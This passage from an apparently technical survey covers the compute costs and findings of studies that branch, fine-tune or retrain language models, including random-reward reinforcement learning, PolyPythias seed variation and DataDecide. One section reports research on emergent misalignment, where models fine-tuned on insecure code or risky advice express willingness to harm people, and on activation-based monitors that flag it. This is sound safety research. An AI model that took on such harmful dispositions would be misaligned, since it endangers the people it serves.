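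A branch from a run with a constant learning rate still needs a control, because cooling down also changes the model. The researcher has to cool down both the branch and the original in the same way. For a checkpoint at 300 billion tokens, two cool-downs of 50 billion tokens each would add a third to the compute used so far.

### Branching early in training

A late branch cannot show how a model would have developed if something had been different from the start. In Pythia, induction heads form and the unembedding matrix reorganises within the first few thousand steps. A branch at 93% of training can show whether new data weakens such a structure, but not whether the structure needed particular data to form. Particular data may have been essential earlier even if changing the data late has no effect.

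An early branch could test that, but branching the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 and training it to the end would take about 33,300 A100-hours, compared with 33,500 for the whole run. Speck and Shepard trained all 32 of their models from scratch. Branching the 24 changed models from their twins at step 200 would have saved only 1.6% of the training steps.

Running the Pythia branch only to step 10,000 would take about 2,100 A100-hours and would be enough to show whether a change in the data delays the formation of the induction circuit. Another option is to run the same short stage of reinforcement learning from successive checkpoints, to test what the model can learn at each point in training.

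A short branch cannot show whether an effect lasts. Fifty steps after Speck and Shepard inserted a prose passage, models trained on it predicted it measurably better than models trained on a different passage, with all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, although they could have missed a small one. A branch that stopped at step 250 would have shown only that the model had learned the passage. Finding that the effect had faded required the other 97% of the run.

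## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as shorter trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on example answers, can take fewer than 50 steps, compared with 143,000 for a Pythia run. With runs that short, a researcher can save a checkpoint every few steps, repeat the run with many seeds, or start a run from each checkpoint of a longer one. Some studies use short runs to find out how a behaviour appears during fine-tuning. Others use them to test what the model had already learned by the starting checkpoint.

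### Training a small adapter

Most of these studies leave the model's own parameters unchanged. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor α is fixed. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

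For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters instead of the full matrix's 16.8 million. Adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of OLMo 2 7B have about 20 million parameters. Saving them takes 40 MB in a 16-bit format, compared with about 15 GB for the whole model. A checkpoint with 32-bit parameters and Adam's running averages takes only 240 MB, so researchers can easily keep everything they need for an exact branch.

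LoRA reduces compute much less than it reduces storage. It skips only the part of the backward pass that computes updates for the frozen parameters, so training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. Fine-tuning takes little compute mainly because it uses little data.

### What a set of runs costs

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a rank-32 fine-tune on 4,100 examples takes 20 to 75 minutes on one H100- or H200-class GPU, depending on the model's size. The table compares this with pretraining OLMo 2 7B, using the earlier estimate of 141,000 H100-hours.

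| Training | GPU-hours | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining OLMo 2 7B once | 141,000 | 100% |
| One fine-tune | 0.3 to 1.25 | under 0.001% |
| Ten datasets with ten seeds each | 33 to 125 | 0.02 to 0.09% |

At $2 per hour, the hundred fine-tunes cost at most $250 and the pretraining run $282,000.

Saving many checkpoints also takes little storage if only the adapters are saved. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saved adapters for a 14-billion-parameter model every five steps over about 2,100 steps. At rank 32, those 420 checkpoints would take up roughly 115 GB, compared with 12 TB for full copies of the model.

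Reinforcement learning needs more compute per token because the model has to generate its own training text. A typical LoRA setup uses about 2N operations to generate a token, 4N to recompute its probability under the current and original models, and 4N for the update, or 10N in total. Generation also uses the GPU inefficiently because the model produces each answer one token at a time. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) used only about 17 H200-hours for an experiment with 64 runs of 500 updates on 7-billion-parameter models. Pairs of runs shared their generated answers, which saved some compute.

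Large-scale reinforcement learning involves long trajectories. The extended run for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, took 113,000 H100-hours, almost as much as pretraining OLMo 2 7B. Some generated answers produce no update, because the method only compares the rewards of answers to the same question, and sometimes those rewards are all the same. Ettinger and colleagues keep generating until they have a full batch of answers that do produce an update.

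### Learning from coin tosses

In the form of reinforcement learning that Mao and colleagues used, the model answers each question several times. Normally, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is then

(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, for example, give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.

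Earlier studies had found that some models get better at mathematics even when a coin toss decides every reward. Some researchers attributed this to test questions in the pretraining data, others to side effects of the training algorithm. Mao and colleagues argue that the starting model matters too. A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from what the model had already learned and from the wording of the prompts.

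They tested this on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. From each checkpoint they made four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards, 444 in total. Each run trained a rank-8 adapter for 500 updates, using one arithmetic word problem and four answers per update. They generated new problems in the style of a grade-school maths test and used 200 others as the test set. Even at an hour per run, the experiment would take 0.3% as long as pretraining the model.

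The table shows accuracy on the test problems at seven of the checkpoints, as percentages. The averages are calculated from the published results of individual runs.

| Checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards, average (range) | Random rewards, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 (0 to 2) | 1.0 (0 to 2) |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 (3.5 to 8.5) | 3.0 (0 to 4.5) |
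| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 (16.5 to 55) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4) |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 82.0 (61.5 to 90.5) | 6.8 (2 to 13) |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5 | 99.4 (98.5 to 100) | 40.3 (2.5 to 77.5) |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0 | 99.4 (98.5 to 100) | 7.3 (0 to 20) |
| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5 | 99.4 (99 to 100) | 13.8 (0 to 23.5) |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages in how a model responds to rewards. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and neither correct nor random rewards help. It then becomes "receptive", when correct rewards work but random ones hardly do. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic" (self-taught), when some runs improve greatly with random rewards.

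A checkpoint's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can gain from reinforcement learning. The model scored 3.5% at both 462 and 839 billion tokens, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The later model may have produced more correct answers for the rewards to reinforce, since the 3.5% counts only its single most likely answer to each problem. Progress across checkpoints was also uneven. One run from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens reached 72.5%, but none from the next checkpoint exceeded 19.5%. A study with few checkpoints or seeds could easily have been wrong about when the model became able to make large gains.

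The evidence for the self-taught stage comes from a minority of runs. With random rewards, 15 of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints finished at 50% accuracy or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% but later fell below it. Average accuracy across all 96 rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%.

The scoring method affects the results even more. Some models answered the problem and then invented another one, so the scoring program could take a number from the answer to the invented problem. Ignoring everything after the start of a new question raised the score at the end of pretraining from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of the apparent gain from correct rewards at that checkpoint may therefore come from learning to stop after the answer. Mao and colleagues have not validated this alternative scoring rule. The 15 high-scoring runs with random rewards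 also did much worse under a stricter rule that required the answer in the requested format, and none reached 50%.

In the 64-run experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it generates. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same saved answers with the same coin tosses. When both were trained on the mid-training model's answers, the mid-training model gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining model gained 2.9. When both were trained on the pretraining model's answers, the mid-training model gained 4.5 points and the pretraining model gained 0.6. Only one of six planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both models learned from the pretraining model's answers, and the mid-training model's score changed more, up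 or down, than the pretraining model's.

Under the alternative scoring rule, the mid-training model rose from 14.5% to about 39%, close to where the pretraining model had started. Over the same training, the share of its answers with a standard answer marker fell from 93.5% to about half. Random rewards may have helped it mainly by moving it away from a way of answering that had lowered its score.

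Another experiment replaced the arithmetic problems in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy changed by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs, with both gains and losses, and one run reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run changed by that much. The instruction was therefore enough to produce large changes in accuracy, even without a problem to solve.

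The study gives good evidence that random rewards draw on abilities from earlier training, but it does not identify which data produced those abilities. Mid-training added grade-school maths problems, changed the rest of the data mixture and lowered the learning rate, all at once. A further experiment could separate the effect of the new data from that of the learning rate by training the last pretraining checkpoint on 5 billion more tokens of the original mixture, at the mid-training learning rate. This would take about 180 H100-hours. Repeating the random-reward runs from the resulting checkpoint would show whether the new data mattered.

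The timing also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards hardly helped with arithmetic but raised accuracy on questions about invented facts in the prompt from 3% to about 97%. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went through a similar sequence on arithmetic, although random rewards produced large gains only later in mid-training. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, random rewards did not work at any of the four checkpoints tested.

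### What the Olmo 3 checkpoints add

Ai2 also used reinforcement learning on base models to test mixtures of mid-training data while developing Olmo 3. For outside researchers, it released the RL-Zero models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. The release includes four datasets (mathematics, code, instruction following, and all three combined) and a series of checkpoints for each.

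RL-Zero is useful because the earlier training data is public too. If a way of reasoning becomes more common during reinforcement learning, researchers can check whether the model had already seen it in mid-training. They can also search the data for test problems, which could settle disputes about contamination like the one over random rewards in Qwen models. They can use the checkpoints to see when a behaviour strengthens in these runs, but they need more seeds to find out whether the timing is typical.

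The Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 are harder to interpret. They are fine-tuned on example answers, then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the pairs for the Think models, the preferred answers come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. A behaviour that appears at this stage could therefore come from Qwen. Checkpoints from the end of each stage can show which stage changed a behaviour, but not when in that stage it changed or whether the change was sudden.

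### When does emergent misalignment appear?

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. If the change happens at a particular point in fine-tuning, a developer might be able to stop training before then.

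In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for that point in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds, and trained others on secure code as a control. At each checkpoint, the model completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference in average score between the secure-code and insecure-code versions.

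With one seed, the difference in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply to 3.06 by the end. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of the insecure coding skill. The listed checkpoints are mostly four steps apart, and each step uses 128 examples, so the change could have been gradual over several hundred examples.

Adding a second seed changed the conclusions considerably. With the first seed alone, two models became significantly misaligned, and with the second alone, five did. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so with both. The timing also varied for the Qwen3 model, whose last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

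Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, which kept at least 90% of the coding skill in five of the seven affected runs. But they count a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the control is not statistically significant, so a small amount of misalignment could remain. Stopping early worked poorly for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and the misalignment appeared too early to avoid without losing much of what the training was meant to teach.

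In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition using a rank-1 adapter. Rao and colleagues looked for this transition in their own adapter by comparing its position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and later. Their measure is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and such signs of a transition did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

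They also found that a difference in answer length had skewed one result, an error that could affect similar experiments. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist further risky training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

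Plotting misalignment against training steps can make a smooth change look sudden if the model learns the narrow task quickly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares misalignment with training loss instead, mainly in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the loss fell, with some fluctuations. None of the learning-rate schedules tested produced a run that learned the task equally well with clearly less misalignment.

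Testing behaviour at every checkpoint can take more compute than the training. Rao and colleagues used 50 answers to each of eight questions, so testing all 420 checkpoints would require 168,000 answers, and another model has to judge each one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measurement that takes less compute because it runs only 115 neutral prompts through the model and generates no answers. It tracks how far the activations have moved along seven directions linked to traits such as harmlessness and power-seeking.

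One study trained rank-16 adapters on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven datasets and three seeds. Each of the 84 runs had 13 checkpoints, for a total of 1,092. The study fitted a monitor for misaligned answers on four of the datasets and tested it on the other three. The monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning no later than the first checkpoint above that threshold.

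These results also show that size alone does not determine which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, but harmful financial or professional advice was enough to cause it in the much smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues studied.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Like a late branch, fine-tuning starts with most of the model's structure in place, so it cannot show how that structure formed. Zhang and colleagues found that the starting model influences which questions get harmful answers after fine-tuning. That model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterwards. The rest may depend on the fine-tuning data or on chance.

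Results from low-rank adapters may also not carry over to pretraining, because pretraining can change every parameter freely. Nghiem and colleagues found that adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 moved the activations in similar directions, and that full fine-tuning on the harmful datasets moved them in nearly the same direction as LoRA. But with full fine-tuning, the movement reached its full size by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. A gradual change in a LoRA run may therefore look like a sudden jump when all the parameters can change. The direction of a change seems more likely than its timing to carry over to other kinds of training.

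Some evidence suggests that the order in which models become able to learn a task does not depend on the training method. Mao and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning results with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, with and without the numbers. Complete solutions became effective earlier in pretraining, while solutions without numbers worked best later, much like correct and random rewards respectively. The comparison is only qualitative, because the two methods may have differed in the amount of training and in evaluation, and the fine-tuning results for individual seeds are not available.

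Reinforcement learning runs also lack the shared data order that makes Pythia's models easier to compare. Each model trains on its own answers, so two runs soon have different data even if they start with the same questions. Training every run on the same saved answers solves this problem but changes the method, because the model no longer learns from its own attempts.

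## PolyPythias: more seeds or a larger model

Pretraining takes so much more compute than fine-tuning that a team with a fixed budget often must choose between many runs of a small model and one run of a large model. The original Pythia suite has one seed per size. For the 2025 extension, *PolyPythias*, EleutherAI and its collaborators trained only small models, but with nine new seeds at each size.

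### Fifty runs at five sizes

PolyPythias adds nine runs each for models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original run, which the team calls seed 0, there are ten runs per size. The new runs follow Pythia's recipe on the standard Pile and have checkpoints at the same 154 steps. The 6,930 new checkpoints take up about 1.9 TB at two bytes per parameter.

The training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so changing the seed produces different sequences from the same documents. A researcher can't compare how two runs with different seeds learned exactly the same training sequence. No run completes a pass through the Pile, so different seeds probably also leave out different text.

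EleutherAI published the shuffled data for each seed so researchers can match each checkpoint to the text the model had been trained on, but the release has had some gaps. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues had to leave out seed 2 in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) because its data indices were missing. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports three missing checkpoints among the 410-million-parameter runs.

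The *PolyPythias* download page also lists six runs at 160 million parameters that separate the two effects of a seed. Three differ from the original run only in data order, and three only in initial parameters. Nishida and colleagues used both sets to study which kinds of text move the parameters towards their final values at each stage of training. The runs with different initial parameters gave very similar results, while one run with a different data order deviated somewhat more. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that data order matters more than initial parameters.

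The *PolyPythias* paper describes three earlier sets of repeated runs. The MultiBERTs (2022) are 25 runs of BERT, which fills in missing words, but only five have checkpoints from during training. A 2021 set has ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. In 2024, another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 type, each on 210 billion tokens. These would be the most useful for studying whether seeds still matter in larger models, but their checkpoints are not public. By the 6ND rule, the ten runs together took four times as many operations as the largest Pythia model, or roughly 200,000 A100-hours at EleutherAI's rule-of-thumb speed.

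### What repeats from seed to seed

PolyPythias tested the models on multiple-choice questions at 27 checkpoints per run. Apart from two failed runs at 410 million parameters, accuracy followed much the same curve for every seed of a given size. It improved most after step 1,000, then dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at the four smaller sizes. A single run could not have shown whether this drop was typical.

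The runs agree much less on individual answers. The team measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would predict. Agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The team suspects that agreement peaked early because all the models at first settled on the same wrong answers. Other seeds are therefore fairly likely to show the same accuracy curve as a single run, but not to learn a particular fact at the same point in training.

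Scores on gender-bias tests also varied widely between seeds. PolyPythias attributes this more to the tests, some of which are short or have poor questions, than to real differences in bias. Either way, bias scores from a single run, such as those in the pronoun-swap experiment, are weak evidence.

The models' internal representations developed much more consistently. The team trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same person. The probes' accuracy curves correlated at 0.99 on average between model sizes. For this kind of question, a 14-million-parameter model is a good guide to a 410-million-parameter one.

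Other researchers have used the extra seeds to check findings from the original runs. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the task in which John gives a drink to someone and the model should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000, the original 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 32% of cases, although its general loss was falling. They trace this partly to attention heads that copy the repeated name before the head that later suppresses it has developed much. Without training any new models, they found the same dip below 50% in all nine other runs they tested at this size, with an average low of 28%. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that the dip occurs in at least 66% of runs.

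For very small models, the measurements themselves need little hardware. Rivière and Trott (2025) used a laptop and a GPU server for *Start Making Sense(s)*, which looks for attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb". They repeated their analysis of training on all the seeds of the 14-million-parameter model rather than assume that a result from one seed would hold for the others.

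Some questions require at least two training runs. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* tests whether single neurons in one model have counterparts in a model trained with a different seed. The researchers matched each neuron with the most similar one in the other model. They then randomly rotated one model's activations, which mixes its neurons together but preserves the distances between activations, and repeated the matching. If single neurons had no special role, the rotation would make no difference. The original neurons matched better than the rotated ones by 0.003 in average correlation at the start of training and by 0.014 at the end, with most of the increase after step 30,000. This gap grew at all five model sizes, but the study used only one pair of seeds per size, so it cannot show whether size affects the gap.

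### Training maps and the two failed runs

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked during training and accuracy dropped suddenly. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence* identified the same two runs by comparing the models' predictions at the end of training. Both differed much more from the other runs than those runs differed from one another.

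The PolyPythias team also looked for signs of failure in the parameters. At every checkpoint, they calculated summary statistics, such as the average size and variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own typical statistics, and the chance of moving to another state at the next checkpoint depends only on the current one. An algorithm finds the states and probabilities that best explain the data. The team used five states and called each run's sequence of states its training map.

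Stable runs passed through the five states in order. The table shows the average step at which they moved to the next state, with the variation between seeds. The figures for the largest size leave out the two failed runs.

| Model | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 | To state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
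| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

At the four smaller sizes, the phases occur at nearly the same steps for every seed. At 410 million parameters, the timing varies far more, even among the stable runs, and the team leaves the reason to future work. One passage of the paper places the transitions to states 3 and 4 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these figures.

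The two failed runs entered state 3 too early, never reached state 4 in the normal way, and later fell back to an earlier state. Their maps differed from those of the other runs long before their test scores dropped. This suggests a developer could use a map to stop a failing run early.

To test that idea, PolyPythias counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict the run's final accuracy. The prediction explained 41% of the variation between seeds at 70 million parameters, 3% at 160 million and 99% at 410 million. The 99% comes mainly from the difference between the two failed runs and the eight stable ones. The 41% is no evidence of a link. The five counts have a fixed total, so only four can vary freely, and a regression on four variables unrelated to accuracy would explain 44% of the variation among ten runs on average.

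The maps carry over between most sizes. PolyPythias assigned states to the 410-million-parameter runs using hidden Markov models fitted to smaller runs. The predictions explained 96 to 97% of the variation when the hidden Markov model was fitted to the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter runs, but only 18% when it was fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs.

But the team needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction. Stopping a failed 410-million-parameter run at that point saves 16% of its compute, or about 410 A100-hours. With two failures in ten runs, that saves about 3% of the total compute. The maps are therefore more useful for describing a failure afterwards than for saving compute.

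### What one large run would buy

According to Pythia's GPU-hour table, training nine new seeds at each of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters takes about 36,700 A100-hours, about half as many as one run of the 12-billion-parameter model. The table does not cover the two smallest PolyPythias sizes. If each run at those sizes took no longer than one at 70 million parameters, all 45 new runs took at most 46,000 hours. Nine new seeds at all eight of Pythia's original sizes would have taken over 1.2 million hours.

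How much the extra runs can show depends on the question. Suppose an outcome, such as a failed run or a missing ability, occurs with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An outcome that occurs in 10% of training runs has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three seeds and a 65% chance in ten. It takes 29 seeds to raise the chance to 95%.

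If the outcome is a number, such as a test score or the step at which a circuit forms, the researcher usually wants to know its standard deviation across seeds. When the results follow a bell curve, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about

1 ÷ √(2(n − 1))

That is 50% for three runs and 24% for ten. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

The table applies both formulas to the 72,300 A100-hours of one 12-billion-parameter run. The third column gives the rarest outcome that has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

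| Model | Number of runs | Rarest outcome likely to appear | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 142 | 2% | 6% |
| 160M | 70 | 4% | 9% |
| 410M | 28 | 10% | 14% |
| 1.4B | 10 | 26% | 24% |
| 2.8B | 5 | 45% | 35% |
| 6.9B | 2 | 78% | 71% |
| 12B | 1 | 95% | no estimate |

A small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of how common an outcome is. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. They are also weak evidence that larger models are less stable. None of the forty runs at smaller sizes failed, but if two failures fell at random among all fifty runs, both would occur at the same model size 18% of the time.

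The number of seeds a comparison needs also depends on the size of the effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on an artificial bracket language first makes it better at learning ordinary text. The main experiments used one run per configuration to save compute, and the researchers then checked one comparison with three seeds. Bracket training raised the average test score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the average score without it varied by only 0.5 points across seeds. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and scores without bracket training varied by 1.6 points. One run would have been enough to find the average gain, but three were too few to tell whether grammar improved.

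### When a single run can mislead

The standard deviation is a poor summary when runs fall into separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studies this case with far more seeds than any pretraining suite has. In one experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs solved the 40-digit sums and others failed almost completely, with few in between.

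As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one seed per size would probably see the jump and could easily conclude that models below that size can't learn the ability, though some did. Each run took at most six hours on one A100, so 200 seeds took at most 1,200 A100-hours per model size, less than half the A100-hours of one 410-million-parameter Pythia run.

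Repeating full pretraining hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so for larger models the researchers started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each data mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller models split into two groups. One got almost no answers right, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The low-scoring group had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All the larger models scored at about the guessing level or higher.

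This method takes little enough compute to repeat many times, but all 80 copies have the same earlier layers. It can therefore show variation in how a model relearns a skill, but not variation that arises earlier in pretraining.

The groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy, so they did not come from the scoring method alone. The training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster, so a team that checks only its training loss would not know which group its model belongs to.

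Runs can also fail with an ordinary training recipe. For *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, changing only the initial parameters and the data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, where lower is better. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Three failures in eight are compatible with a true failure rate between 9% and 76%. None of the ten Pythia runs of similar size failed, but the recipes differ in many ways. For example, Oskin's batches held 1/64 as many tokens.

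The failed models also looked easier to interpret. Oskin measured how well a neuron's weights reveal which inputs activate it, and all three failed models scored higher than any of the five good ones. A researcher with only one run could have trained a failed model and reported an unusually good interpretability result. Oskin avoided this by excluding models based on perplexity alone, before calculating any interpretability score.

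### Do larger models agree more?

The case for spending the budget on size is that larger models may depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this with five PolyPythias seeds at each size. They measured the average KL divergence between the next-token predictions of different runs and found four phases:

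- Up to about step 16, all the models predict every token with nearly equal probability, so they differ little.
- Between steps 16 and 256, they become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use context and quickly grow apart, although every model's loss keeps falling.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly do and end about as far apart as they started.

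The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the only evidence is the timing. Their five seeds include one of the two failed 410-million-parameter runs, which appears in four of the ten pairs of seeds. The failed run should make the largest models look less alike, so leaving it out would probably strengthen the result.

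Even in the larger models, predictions converge well for common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", but end up further apart for rare words than they were before training. This may explain why κ on test questions stays near 0.5 while the average predictions of larger models move closer together, since the answers to science questions often depend on less common words.

The results on individual abilities also give some support for using a larger model. Larger models learn to repeat a sequence earlier and more reliably. To find out why, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the main obstacle seems to be learning the right attention pattern. They suggest that each head can learn the pattern independently, so a model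 with more heads has more chances to succeed. In their experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads did improve learning. However, the tasks are simple, and the Pythia models they studied all have fewer than a billion parameters.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* includes a case where results vary more between seeds in larger models. The researchers trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%, because they applied one rule consistently and the seed determined which rule they learned.

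A larger model is therefore more reliable mainly on skills that are easy for its size. The result can still depend on the seed when the model can only just learn a skill, or when the skill has two competing solutions. A 12-billion-parameter model can easily learn to copy a sequence, but the abilities that appear only at that size are the most likely to be near the limit of what it can learn, and smaller models can't be used to study them. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence that seeds still matter in much larger models. A second seed changed the conclusion for several models and the timing in a 235-billion-parameter one.

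One large run may be enough to show that a recipe can produce an ability. If that run fails, the question stays open, because another seed might have succeeded. Claims about when a circuit usually forms, or how often training fails, need repeated runs.

A team can also combine more seeds with larger models. With slightly less compute than one 12-billion-parameter run requires, it could train ten models at 160 million parameters, ten at 410 million and five at 1.4 billion, which would show whether the variation between seeds shrinks with size. Estimating that variation from the smallest models alone would be risky, because in the training maps every 160-million-parameter run left the initial state at step 2,000, while the stable runs at 410 million parameters differed by tens of thousands of steps.

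## DataDecide and EvoLM: training many models to compare choices

Training one recipe with extra seeds shows how much its results vary, but not how the model would have turned out with different data, another optimizer or a different division of training between stages. Comparing two choices over a whole run requires training at least one model with each.

Training every combination of five datasets, four optimizers and three seeds takes 60 runs at a single model size. Developers therefore usually compare options on small models and assume that the best one will also be best for a large model. Testing that assumption means training large models too, including with the options that did badly on small models.

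### DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models at Ai2, one for each combination of 25 text corpora, 14 sizes and three seeds. The sizes range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, which is 0.4 billion tokens for the smallest models and 100 billion for the largest. The release includes more than 30,000 checkpoints.

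Some of the corpora are well-known web collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are controlled variants. Dolma 1.7, for example, appears in full and in versions that leave out program code, both code and mathematics, or Reddit posts. Another series mixes Dolma with a filtered web corpus in three proportions. A researcher can use these variants to study a model trained without any code.

All 75 of the largest runs finished training. At smaller sizes, runs with the second and third seeds stopped once they had used a quarter of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. By the 6ND rule, this limit cut those runs roughly in half at 750 million parameters and hardly affected them at other sizes.

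Magnusson and colleagues put the total at about 820,000 H100-hours, not far below the 977,000 for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. That would cost $1.64 million at $2 per hour. Under the 6ND rule, the runs add up to about 8.8 × 10²² operations, four times as many as the largest Pythia model required. At 38% of peak speed, they would take only 65,000 H100-hours. Small models use large GPUs inefficiently, and failed runs or experiments outside the released suite may account for some of the difference.

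### How often do small models pick the better corpus?

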